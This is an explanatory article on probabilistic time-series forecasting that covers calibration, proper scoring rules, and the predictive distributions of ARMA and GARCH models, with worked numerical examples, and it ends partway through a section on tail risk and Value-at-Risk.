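# ARMA, GARCH and Gaussian process models in probabilistic forecasting, and the limits of their assumptions

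## What is a probabilistic forecast, and how is one judged?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible values of a future quantity, whereas a conventional forecast gives a single number. ARMA, GARCH and Gaussian process models can all be used to compute such a distribution from past values. An ARMA (autoregressive moving-average) model expresses each value as a linear function of earlier values and shocks. A GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) model forecasts how variable the next value will be. A Gaussian process model treats all past and future values as jointly normal, with a formula for the covariance between the values at any two times. The uncertainty in each forecast depends on the model's assumed form, so a wrong assumption can make that uncertainty badly wrong even when the central forecast is reasonable.

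A stocking decision shows why that uncertainty matters. In the textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty*, a baker decides each morning how many bagels to bake. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, and the baker gives away whatever is left. The forecast for the day's demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80. Baking 500 would leave an even chance of running out, and each missing bagel forgoes $1.40 of profit, while each surplus one wastes only 10 cents. An extra bagel is worth baking as long as $1.40 times the probability of selling it exceeds 10 cents times the probability of not selling it. Expected profit is therefore highest at the quantity that covers demand with probability 1.40/(1.40 + 0.10), or about 93%. If demand is normally distributed, that quantity is about 620. With a standard deviation of 20 and the same mean and prices, it would be about 530.

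The baker needs a predictive distribution, the probability distribution that a forecaster states for a future value, given the data so far. F(y) denotes the stated probability that the value will be at most y. The quantile at level τ is the number q for which F(q) = τ, so 618 is the baker's 93% quantile. A pair of quantiles bounds a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. The baker's 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles give a 95% interval of roughly 340 to 660 bagels. Other decisions depend on other parts of the distribution. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) cites hospital planning, balancing electricity supply and demand, and financial risk management, where the tails matter more than the expected outcome.

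Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes prediction intervals, which concern a future value, from confidence intervals, which concern a fixed unknown such as a baker's average demand. More data can narrow a confidence interval almost to a point, but tomorrow's demand would still vary even if the baker knew the average exactly. For nearly all models, prediction intervals widen with the horizon h, the number of steps ahead being forecast, because errors accumulate. A 95% interval applies to one future value at a time, so over twelve months with independent errors, there is a 46% chance that at least one month falls outside its interval.

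### The vocabulary of time series

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, such as the hourly wind speed at one site. *Stationary Processes*, a chapter in a standard textbook, notes that forecasting a series from its own past requires something about it to stay constant. The usual assumption is stationarity, which means that the statistical behaviour of the series does not change over time. In the commonly used version, set out in Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity*, the mean and variance are constant, and the covariance between two values depends only on how far apart they are in time. Consumer prices are not stationary because they keep rising, but their monthly changes may be. Ice cream sales are not stationary because their mean depends on the month. But an animal population that rises and falls in cycles of irregular length can be stationary, because nobody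 can tell from the calendar when the next peak will come.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its earlier values at a given lag. Warm days tend to follow warm days, so daily temperature has a positive autocorrelation at a lag of one day. White noise has a constant mean, a constant variance and no autocorrelation at any lag. An example is a series of die rolls with the average of 3.5 subtracted from each.

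An innovation is the part of the next observation that the past does not predict. Chatfield's example of a simple model, the first-order autoregression or AR(1), makes it explicit:

x(t) = α·x(t−1) + ε(t)

Here x(t) is the value at time t, measured from its long-run mean, α is a constant between −1 and 1, and ε(t) is the innovation. Suppose α is 0.8 and yesterday was 10 degrees above the mean. The prediction for today is 8 degrees above the mean, and if today turns out to be 11 degrees above it, the innovation is 3. If the innovations are normal with standard deviation σ, the predictive distribution for today is normal with mean 8 and the same standard deviation.

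### What the models take for granted

That AR(1) forecast is parametric because, once the modeller has chosen its form, a few numbers (the mean, α and σ) determine the entire predictive distribution. Estimation can change those numbers but not the form. Gaussian processes are harder to classify. Besher and colleagues call them Bayesian nonparametric methods, which is partly justified because a Gaussian process does not restrict a series to a curve with a fixed number of coefficients. In forecasting, however, the modeller still chooses a kernel (the function that gives the covariance between any two times), sets its scale and length with a few hyperparameters, and obtains a normal predictive distribution. A Gaussian process forecast is therefore about as vulnerable to a wrong choice of form as an ARMA forecast. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors, and foundation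 models, which are large networks pretrained on many series, fix less of the form in advance.

A parametric forecast rests on three kinds of assumptions, which can fail separately. The first is about how past values affect the next one. An AR(1) model makes the next value a linear function of the current value plus random error, so it would misrepresent a river that responds to rain only once the soil is saturated. The second is about the shape of the error distribution. The usual 95% interval, the point forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, requires normal errors. Chatfield warns in particular about asymmetry and about heavy tails, where large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. The third is stability over time, which a forecaster relies on when applying a model estimated on old data to new data. A model of a town's electricity demand may describe the dependence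 and the error shape correctly and still forecast badly after the largest factory closes.

The three model families developed in different fields. Peter Whittle described the general ARMA model in a 1951 thesis, and George Box and Gwilym Jenkins made it a standard tool with their 1970 book, which set out a procedure for choosing and estimating a model. Robert Engle introduced a model of changing variance in 1982, using United Kingdom inflation as the example, and Tim Bollerslev generalised it to GARCH in 1986. Gaussian process prediction has roots in mining, where it is called kriging after Danie Krige, a South African engineer who estimated ore grades from scattered samples in the early 1950s. Georges Matheron developed the theory in the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers adopted the method in the 1990s, and two of them, Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams, wrote the standard textbook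 on it in 2006.

### Calibration and sharpness

One outcome can seldom show that a probabilistic forecast was wrong, since events with a probability of 10% do happen, so judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and outcomes. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The simplest check is to compare coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals, with the stated, or nominal, share.

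Checking coverage at only one level can hide errors at other levels. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, examined 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre on the border of Oregon and Washington. The 90% intervals from an autoregressive model with a normal predictive distribution contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%. A normal distribution produces this pattern when the actual errors have a narrower peak and heavier tails, though a variance that changes over time could also produce it.

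The probability integral transform (PIT) checks calibration at every level at once. It is the predictive distribution function evaluated at the outcome, p = F(x). If the baker's forecast has mean 500 and standard deviation 80 and demand turns out to be 580, p is 0.84. When the forecasts are right, outcomes fall below the 10% quantile 10% of the time, below the 20% quantile 20% of the time, and so on. The values of p are then uniform between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram often indicates predictive distributions that are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle indicates distributions that are too wide, and a triangular shape indicates bias. Formal tests of model fit also use this uniformity.

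A good forecast needs a flat PIT histogram, but a flat histogram is far from enough to show that a forecast is good, as a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues demonstrates. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster knows μ and states exactly that distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always states the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The "unfocused" forecaster averages the right distribution with a copy of it shifted one unit up or down at random. "Hamill's" forecaster, named after the researcher who devised a similar example, picks at random among three wrong forecasts: one centred too high, one centred too low and one too wide. All four have PIT histograms that look flat.

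| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The four have nearly the same coverage but differ in width and in the two scores in the last columns, for which lower is better. Sharpness is how concentrated a predictive distribution is, whatever the outcome. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast good, since anyone can state a narrow distribution, so Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

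Even that principle needs care when calibration is checked only by average coverage. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a series whose spread depends on its latest value and compared several rules for making 95% intervals. Intervals from the true conditional distribution covered 95.0% of outcomes, with an average width of 4.00. Another rule achieved the same coverage with an average width of 3.79 by shrinking the interval to a single point when the spread was greatest. The true distribution scored better, 9.55 against 10.64, under a score that adds the interval's width to a penalty proportional to the distance of each miss, where lower is better.

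### Scoring rules

That penalty is an example of a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a number to a forecast and its outcome. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states the distribution they believe. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards. Most later work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats them as penalties, so that a forecaster who believes G expects to do no better by stating any other distribution F:

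expected S(G, X) ≤ expected S(F, X), when X follows G

Tuning a forecast to an improper score can make it far too confident. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with five runs of a weather model. They built normal forecasts centred on the average of the five runs, with a standard deviation equal to r times the spread among them. The runs differed too little from one another, with typical errors about 1.55 times the typical spread. All four proper scores they tried were best with r above 1, at values from 1.62 to 2.41. The forecast density at the outcome was best at r = 0.05, and the probability within one millibar of the outcome was best at r = 0.02. Both of these scores are improper, and tuning r to either would have produced forecasts with almost no uncertainty.

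Three proper scores are common in time-series work. For a predictive density f, the log score is

LogS = −log f(x)

which for a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ equals ½·log(2πσ²) + (x − μ)²/(2σ²). The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole distribution function with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a normal forecast, with z = (x − μ)/σ, this becomes σ·{z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π}, where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The CRPS has the same unit as the data and reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. It also works where there is no ordinary density, as with a rainfall forecast that gives positive probability to exactly zero.

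The pinball loss scores a single quantile. In the form that Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, give, the loss for a forecast q of the quantile at level τ is

(x − q)·(τ − 1{x ≤ q})

so an outcome above q costs τ per unit of distance and an outcome below it costs 1 − τ. The average of this loss over all levels, doubled, is the CRPS. At the baker's own level of 14/15, $1.50 times the pinball loss is the money lost by baking q bagels when x would have been right.

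Now suppose the forecaster states a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 20, when the correct standard deviation is 80. Demand is 520 on one day and 600 on another. The overconfident forecast and the correct one score as follows:

| Score | Demand 520, stated s.d. 20 | Demand 520, stated s.d. 80 | Demand 600, stated s.d. 20 | Demand 600, stated s.d. 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 4.41 | 5.33 | 16.41 | 6.08 |
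| CRPS | 12.0 | 20.7 | 88.7 | 63.0 |
| Pinball loss, 93% quantile | 0.7 | 6.9 | 65.6 | 1.3 |

The overconfident forecast does better under all three scores when demand is 520 and worse when it is 600. One day at 600 cancels the advantage from about eleven days at 520 under the log score, ten under the pinball loss and only three under the CRPS. A day at 700 would cancel about fifty days' advantage under the log score, but still only four under the CRPS. The log score of a normal forecast grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the mean. The CRPS grows linearly with that distance, so the gap between the two forecasts levels off at about 34 bagels however extreme the outcome.

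The choice of score can therefore change a ranking. The log score penalises forecasts that understate the tails, but a few extreme cases can decide the comparison. In the pressure data, the log score was best at r = 2.41, a larger value than for the other three proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this to cases where the five runs happened to agree closely. They prefer the CRPS because it is less sensitive to such cases. That lower sensitivity is a drawback for a bank that cares mainly about rare losses, and the pinball loss at the relevant quantile suits its purpose better.

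Comparisons across many series often also report the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the mean absolute error of the point forecasts divided by the in-sample error of a naive forecast, such as one that repeats the last value. MASE puts series with different units on one scale, but it does not assess the forecasts' stated uncertainty.

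## How does an ARMA model turn past values into a predictive distribution?

The AR(1) model described earlier predicts each value from the one before it. ARMA models can also use older values and past innovations. In both cases the forecaster splits a future value into a part the data already determine and a part that depends on future innovations.

An autoregressive model of order p, or AR(p), makes each value a weighted sum of the previous p values plus an innovation:

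x(t) = φ₁·x(t−1) + … + φₚ·x(t−p) + ε(t)

As before, x(t) is measured from its long-run mean, and the innovation ε(t) has mean 0 and variance σ². φ now denotes an autoregressive coefficient (α in the earlier example), not the normal density. A few lags are enough to produce cycles. Cryer and Chan's textbook chapter *Forecasting* includes an AR(3) model of the square root of Canadian hare numbers, and its forecasts still follow the population's rough cycle 25 years ahead.

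A moving-average model of order q, or MA(q), uses the q most recent innovations instead of past values:

x(t) = ε(t) + θ₁·ε(t−1) + θ₂·ε(t−2) + …

Suppose an unexpected promotion raises a shop's sales by 100 units this week, but 40 of those buyers would otherwise have come next week. An MA(1) with θ₁ = −0.4 describes this pattern, and by the second week after the promotion its effect is gone. In an autoregressive model, by contrast, the effect fades gradually. An ARMA(p,q) model combines the two:

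x(t) = φ₁·x(t−1) + … + φₚ·x(t−p) + ε(t) + θ₁·ε(t−1) + …

Some textbooks put minus signs in front of the θ terms, so the same model can appear with opposite signs in two places.

The forecaster cannot observe the innovations directly, but for an MA(1) can recover them one after another from ε(t) = x(t) − θ₁·ε(t−1), starting with a guess of 0 for the first. If θ₁ lies between −1 and 1, the model is called invertible, and the effect of that guess shrinks toward zero over time.

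### Trends, seasons and exponential smoothing

ARMA models describe stationary series. If a series drifts, as consumer prices do, forecasters usually difference it, replacing the values with their changes, x(t) − x(t−1). An ARIMA(p,d,q) model is an ARMA(p,q) model of a series that has been differenced d times. The simplest case, ARIMA(0,1,0), is the random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an innovation. To return to the original scale, the forecaster adds the forecast changes to the last observed value, as the University of Leicester's *Forecasting with ARMA Models* explains.

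Seasonal models add terms at a lag of one year. The notation is ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)m, where m is the number of periods in a year and P, D and Q count the seasonal terms. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, write the model with the backshift operator B, which moves a series back one step, so that B·x(t) = x(t−1):

Φ(Bᵐ)·φ(B)·(1 − Bᵐ)ᴰ·(1 − B)ᵈ·x(t) = c + Θ(Bᵐ)·θ(B)·ε(t)

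Here x(t) is the original value, φ(B) stands for 1 − φ₁B − … − φₚBᵖ, and θ(B) stands for 1 + θ₁B + θ₂B² and so on up to lag q. Φ and Θ do the same at seasonal lags, and c is a constant, which produces a trend if the model includes differencing. Multiplying the factors out shows what they do. With monthly data, one ordinary and one seasonal autoregressive term, and no constant, the equation becomes

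x(t) = Φ₁·x(t−12) + φ₁·[x(t−1) − Φ₁·x(t−13)] + ε(t)

A forecast for January starts from last January's value and adds φ₁ times the difference between December's value and the value predicted from the previous December.

Exponential smoothing, a forecasting rule in use since the 1950s, turns out to be a special case. The rule makes each new forecast f(t+1) a weighted average of the latest value and the previous forecast:

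f(t+1) = λ·x(t) + (1 − λ)·f(t)

The ARIMA(0,1,1) model is x(t+1) = x(t) + ε(t+1) + θ₁·ε(t). The best guess for the unknown ε(t+1) is 0, so the forecast is f(t+1) = x(t) + θ₁·ε(t). The innovation ε(t) is the error of the previous forecast, x(t) − f(t), so f(t+1) = (1 + θ₁)·x(t) − θ₁·f(t). This is exponential smoothing with λ = 1 + θ₁. John Muth found the connection in 1960 by starting with exponential smoothing and working back to the process for which it would be the best linear forecast.

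Chatfield stresses that exponential smoothing by itself gives only point forecasts, not a distribution. The ARIMA(0,1,1) model supplies the missing error variance. He thinks it reasonable to use that variance without formally identifying the model, provided the one-step errors show no obvious autocorrelation and the data have no trend or similar feature that needs modelling. Other linear smoothing methods also have ARIMA equivalents. Hyndman and Khandakar note that the nonlinear methods have none, and they call it a "widespread myth" that ARIMA models are more general than exponential smoothing.

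### From innovations to a predictive distribution

For an AR(1), repeated substitution expresses each future value in terms of the latest observation and later innovations, as Lancaster University's *Forecasting (prediction, extrapolation) using ARIMA models* shows:

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + ε(t+1)

x(t+2) = φ²·x(t) + φ·ε(t+1) + ε(t+2)

x(t+3) = φ³·x(t) + φ²·ε(t+1) + φ·ε(t+2) + ε(t+3)

The forecaster knows x(t) and expects each future innovation to be 0. The point forecast h steps ahead is therefore φʰ·x(t), and the other terms make up the forecast error.

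The same separation works for any ARMA model once the forecaster has rewritten it as a weighted sum of innovations:

x(t) = ε(t) + ψ₁·ε(t−1) + ψ₂·ε(t−2) + …

The psi weight ψⱼ is the share of an innovation that remains in the series j steps later. For an AR(1), ψⱼ = φʲ. In general the weights follow from the coefficients one at a time, starting from ψ₀ = 1:

ψⱼ = θⱼ + φ₁·ψⱼ₋₁ + … + φₚ·ψⱼ₋ₚ

where θⱼ is 0 beyond lag q and any ψ with a negative index is 0. An ARMA(1,1) with φ₁ = 0.8 and θ₁ = 0.3 has ψ₁ = 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, then ψ₂ = 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, and each later weight is 0.8 times the one before.

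Writing the sum for time t+h and splitting it at time t gives

x(t+h) = [ψₕ·ε(t) + ψₕ₊₁·ε(t−1) + …] + [ε(t+h) + ψ₁·ε(t+h−1) + … + ψₕ₋₁·ε(t+1)]

The first bracket contains only past innovations and is the point forecast, x̂(t+h). The second contains only future ones and is the forecast error. Because the innovations are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ², the error variance is

V(h) = σ²·(1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψₕ₋₁²)

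If the innovations are also independent and normal, their weighted sum is normal, so the predictive distribution is normal with mean x̂(t+h) and variance V(h). The 95% prediction interval is x̂(t+h) ± 1.96·√V(h). In practice, the forecaster computes the point forecast by applying the ARMA equation step by step, with forecasts in place of future values and 0 in place of future innovations, which avoids summing an infinite series.

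Take an AR(1) with φ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, and let the latest value be 2 units above the mean. The squared weights are 0.64, 0.41 and so on, which gives these forecasts:

| Horizon | Point forecast | Error variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | −0.36 to 3.56 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.64 | −1.23 to 3.79 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 2.05 | −1.78 to 3.83 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.75 | −3.03 to 3.46 |
| Limit | 0 | 2.78 | −3.27 to 3.27 |

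The limit of 2.78 is the long-run variance of the series, 1/(1 − 0.8²). Far enough ahead, the latest observation no longer helps predict the series, and the forecast becomes the climatological forecast from the earlier simulation.

Other models with the same innovation variance give very different uncertainty at long horizons:

| Model, with σ² = 1 | Psi weights | V(1) | V(10) | V(50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
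| MA(1), θ₁ = 0.8 | 0.8, then 0 | 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.8 | 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, … | 1 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1), θ₁ = −0.7 | 0.3 at every lag | 1 | 1.81 | 5.41 |
| Random walk | 1 at every lag | 1 | 10 | 50 |

In a stationary model, the forecast variance levels off as the horizon h grows. If the series had to be differenced, the variance grows without limit because part of every innovation is permanent. Chatfield warns against the common shortcut of multiplying the one-step variance by h, which is correct only for a random walk. For the AR(1) above, the shortcut would make the ten-step interval almost twice as wide as it should be.

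The model determines the joint distribution of all future values, which a list of separate intervals does not convey. Forecast errors at different horizons are correlated because they share innovations, and Dufour (2008) gives the covariances. In the AR(1) example, the two-step error contains 0.8 times the one-step error, so their correlation is 0.62. A shop that orders stock for two days at once needs the variance of the two-day total, which is 4.24. Treating the errors as independent would give only 2.64.

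### Choosing and estimating the model

Box and Jenkins made standard a repeating cycle of identification, estimation and diagnostic checking, as set out in *Stochastic Model Building*, a part of their textbook. During identification, the forecaster differences or transforms the data until they look stationary, then uses the correlations to choose candidate orders. An MA(q) has no autocorrelation beyond lag q, and an AR(p) has no partial autocorrelation (the correlation that remains after allowing for the values in between) beyond lag p. Sample correlations are noisy, and mixed models are particularly hard to recognise from them.

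The usual method of estimation is maximum likelihood, which selects the coefficients that make the observed series most probable. With normal innovations, and apart from an adjustment for the first few observations, the quantity to maximise is

log L = −½·Σ [log(2πσ²) + ε(t)²/σ²]

Each term in the log likelihood is the log density of one observation given the earlier ones. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the total log score of the one-step forecasts within the sample. The fit does not directly use forecasts at longer horizons. Their error variances are calculated from the one-step model using the psi weights.

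Cryer and Chan fit an AR(1) to 35 measurements of a colour property in an industrial process. They estimate φ = 0.57, a mean of 74.3 and an innovation variance of 24.8. The last measurement is 67, so the next forecast is 70.1, with a 95% interval from 60.4 to 79.9. Ten steps ahead, the forecast has returned to the mean of 74.3, and the interval runs from 62.4 to 86.2.

In the checking stage, the forecaster examines the residuals, which are the estimated innovations. If they are autocorrelated, the model does not capture some of the dependence, and the forecaster starts the cycle again.

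This takes judgement and time, and a business may need monthly forecasts for more than a thousand products. Hyndman and Khandakar automated the choice of orders in software for R. For seasonal data, their algorithm first tests whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over time to justify a seasonal difference. It then chooses d with unit-root tests. A unit root is a factor (1 − B) in the model that makes the effect of an innovation permanent. Differencing removes this factor. The algorithm applies the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that there is no unit root, and differences the data until the test no longer rejects that hypothesis. The Dickey-Fuller test takes a unit root as its null hypothesis, which Hyndman and Khandakar think biases the choice towards too much differencing. They believe that over-differencing harms forecasts and widens intervals, though they cite one econometrician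 who disagrees.

The remaining orders come from an information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The original paper used Akaike's criterion (AIC), and current versions of the software, according to *ARIMA modelling in R*, use a form corrected for small samples:

AICc = −2·log L + 2k + 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1)

Here k is the number of estimated parameters, including σ², and n is the number of observations after differencing. The algorithm selects the model with the lowest value among those it fits. The criterion cannot be used to choose d, because likelihoods for data differenced a different number of times are not comparable. Even low limits on the orders allow 480 seasonal models, so the algorithm starts by fitting four simple ones. It then tries small changes to the best model so far and stops when no change lowers the criterion.

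The choice of d, the order of differencing, has the largest effect on long-range uncertainty. An AR(1) with φ = 0.95 (d = 0) and a random walk (d = 1) make almost the same one-step forecasts, with intervals of the same width. Fifty steps ahead, with σ² = 1, the 95% interval is ±6.3 for the AR(1) and ±13.9 for the random walk.

### What the point forecast needs and what the interval needs

The normal interval takes six things for granted:

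- dependence on the past is linear
- the innovations have a constant variance
- the innovations are normal
- the parameters are known
- the orders p, d and q are known
- the process will not change in the future

Dufour derives the best linear point forecast and its error variance by assuming only that the innovations are white noise, whatever the shape of their distribution. Herman Wold proved that every stationary series has such innovations once any perfectly predictable component is removed. Linearity is therefore a weaker assumption than it looks if the aim is only the best linear forecast. But a nonlinear rule can still predict uncorrelated innovations. For the river that responds to rain only once the soil is saturated, a linear forecast could leave no autocorrelation in its errors and still be worse than a forecast that accounts for the soil.

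The normal interval is based on V(h), which measures only the uncertainty from future innovations. *Applied Time Series Analysis* (Dettling, 2014) also lists wrong parameters, wrong orders and a change in the process as sources of forecast uncertainty. Any of these can shift the point forecast, and the interval does not allow for that shift. Software normally computes a plug-in forecast, a predictive distribution that treats the estimated parameters as the true ones. In the colour example, the interval treats φ as exactly 0.57, although the estimate has a standard error of 0.14. Estimation error matters little with long series, but Chatfield warns that it can matter with fewer than about 50 observations.

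The assumption of normal innovations matters far more for the predictive distribution than for the point forecast. According to notes from Simon Fraser University, if the innovations are not normal, the standard error is still a useful summary of accuracy, but the coverage of prediction intervals can be very different from the nominal level. The one-step forecast is affected most because its error is a single innovation. At longer horizons, the error is a sum of several innovations, so it is usually closer to normal.

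When errors are skewed, the mean and median of the predictive distribution differ, so the choice of point forecast matters. The mean minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. Forecasters often reduce skewness by modelling logarithms. Converting the prediction interval's limits back to the original units preserves its coverage, but converting the point forecast gives the median. The mean is larger by a factor of exp(V(h)/2), where V(h) is the variance of the forecast error on the log scale. If that variance is 0.25, the mean is 13% above the median.

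The assumption of constant variance can fail even when the point forecast is good. Hyndman and Khandakar forecast annual US electricity generation from 55 observations with an ARIMA(2,1,2) and an exponential smoothing model, which had very similar in-sample errors. Their point forecasts for the first year ahead differed by less than 2%, at 3,969 billion kilowatt-hours from the ARIMA model and 3,900 from the smoothing model. But the smoothing model's 95% interval, from 3,702 to 4,098, was more than twice as wide as the ARIMA model's, from 3,876 to 4,062. The ARIMA model has a single innovation variance for the whole period, although output grew from about 300 in 1949 to about 3,850 in 2003. The smoothing model's errors are proportional to the level of the series. By the tenth year its interval was almost four times as wide as the ARIMA model's, partly because it also allows the growth rate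 to drift.

Taking logarithms can correct for a variance that rises with the level of the series, but it does not help when calm and turbulent periods alternate at the same level, as they do in share returns. The forecast variance V(h) depends only on σ² and the psi weights, so an ARMA interval for tomorrow's return is as wide after a quiet month as after a crash.

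## How does a GARCH model forecast changing variance?

A GARCH model makes tomorrow's variance depend on the size of recent innovations, so its intervals widen after a crash and narrow as the market calms. It can forecast variance even when past returns (percentage changes in price) do not help predict the direction of the next one. For example, a share might move by 1% a day in quiet months and 3% a day in turbulent ones, with a coin toss deciding between up and down. The returns have no autocorrelation, and the best point forecast is always zero, but after a week of 3% moves, tomorrow's move will probably be 3% too.

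Exchange rates behave similarly. Bollerslev (1987), in *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices*, examined 1,245 daily returns on the pound against the dollar from 1980 to 1985. The Ljung-Box statistic combines the autocorrelations at several lags, here the first ten, and for independent data it would exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. The statistic was 7.64 for the returns and 74.79 for their squares, so the size of the moves was predictable although their direction was not.

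### From ARCH to GARCH

To separate size from direction, the model writes each innovation as

ε(t) = σ(t)·z(t)

where the standardised innovations z(t) are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. σ²(t) is the conditional variance, the variance of the value at time t given everything before it. Its square root, σ(t), is the volatility. In the ARMA models above, σ(t) is the same every day. Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, let it depend on past squared innovations:

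σ²(t+1) = ω + α₁·ε(t)² + α₂·ε(t−1)² + … + αₚ·ε(t−p+1)²

This is the ARCH(p) model. The innovations remain uncorrelated because z(t+1) has mean 0 whatever happened before. Engle applied the model to British inflation and found a significant effect, with estimated variances that rose substantially in the 1970s. He also warned that omitting a relevant variable or a structural change from a model can produce the same clustering of errors. In that case ARCH may still improve on a constant variance, but finding the missing cause would be better.

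In an ARCH(1), a large innovation raises the variance directly for only one period. Longer effects need more lags, and each lag needs a coefficient. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added past conditional variances to the equation. The idea came from a question by the econometrician David Hendry, as Bollerslev (2023), in *The story of GARCH*, recalls. Hendry asked whether ARCH was really a moving-average model for variances, and whether more general ARMA-type models were possible. Bollerslev, then a graduate student, programmed the first GARCH model the next day. The simplest version, GARCH(1,1), is

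σ²(t+1) = ω + α·ε(t)² + β·σ²(t)

Here α (no longer an autoregressive coefficient) sets how strongly the variance reacts to the latest innovation, and β sets how much of the current variance carries over. The constant ω stops the variance from dying away in a long calm. Substituting the equation into itself shows how a single β replaces a long list of lags:

σ²(t+1) = ω/(1 − β) + α·[ε(t)² + β·ε(t−1)² + β²·ε(t−2)² + …]

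The variance forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of all past squared innovations, where the weight is multiplied by β for each day further back.

GARCH also has a direct link to ARMA. Let u(t) = ε(t)² − σ²(t), the part of the squared innovation that the past does not predict. Then

ε(t+1)² = ω + (α + β)·ε(t)² + u(t+1) − β·u(t)

so the squared innovations follow an ARMA(1,1) with autoregressive coefficient α + β. A forecaster can therefore choose the orders of a larger GARCH model from the autocorrelations of the squares, much as Box and Jenkins used those of the series itself.

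### The long-run variance and the way back to it

The conditions ω > 0, α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0 guarantee a positive variance. For stationarity in the sense used so far, the model also needs α + β < 1. The average squared innovation then equals the average conditional variance. Calling both v and taking averages in the GARCH equation gives v = ω + αv + βv, so the long-run variance is

v = ω/(1 − α − β)

To forecast two days ahead, the forecaster needs tomorrow's squared innovation, whose expected value is σ²(t+1). The expected variance on day t+2 is therefore ω + (α + β)·σ²(t+1). Subtracting v leaves (α + β)·[σ²(t+1) − v], so the distance from the long-run level shrinks by the same factor at each step:

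expected σ²(t+h) = v + (α + β)ʰ⁻¹·[σ²(t+1) − v]

Take daily returns in percent with a mean of zero, and let ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90. The long-run variance is 0.02/0.02 = 1, which corresponds to a volatility of 1% a day. Today's conditional variance is also 1 when the market falls by 5%. Tomorrow's variance is

0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.92

and the volatility rises to 1.71%. The excess of 1.92 over the long-run level shrinks by 2% a day, so it halves in about 34 days:

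| Days ahead | Expected variance | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.71% |
| 10 | 2.60 | 1.61% |
| 35 | 1.97 | 1.40% |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.12% |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.00% |

The speed of this return is sensitive to small changes in α + β. The half-life is 23 days when α + β is 0.97 and 69 days when it is 0.99. Bollerslev estimated α = 0.057 and β = 0.921 for the pound, with standard errors of about 0.02 on each, so the half-life was uncertain even with five years of daily data.

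When α + β = 1, the model is called integrated GARCH, or IGARCH. The expected variance no longer returns to any level, and the long-run variance is infinite. If ω is also 0, the equation reduces to σ²(t+1) = α·ε(t)² + (1 − α)·σ²(t), which is exponential smoothing applied to squared innovations. This version forecasts the same variance at every horizon, but Nelson (1990) proved that if a series really followed the equation, its conditional variance would converge to zero. The forecast is an average over possible futures, and a few extreme paths keep that average constant even though the variance shrinks toward zero on almost every path.

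With ω above 0, an IGARCH series can be strictly stationary, meaning that its whole distribution stays the same over time, although its variance is infinite. The variance equation can be rewritten as σ²(t+1) = ω + [β + α·z(t)²]·σ²(t), so each day's variance is the previous day's multiplied by the random factor in brackets, plus ω. The series is strictly stationary if the logarithm of this factor is negative on average, which can hold even if the factor's own average is 1 or slightly more.

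### How the innovation distribution changes the tail

The probability of an extreme loss depends on the distribution of z as well as on the forecast variance. Banks often summarise the tail by the Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that the forecast gives only a small, stated probability of being exceeded. If z is normal, its 1% quantile is −2.33, so the 1% VaR on the day after the 5% fall is 2.33 × 1.71 = 4.0%, compared with 2.3% the day before.

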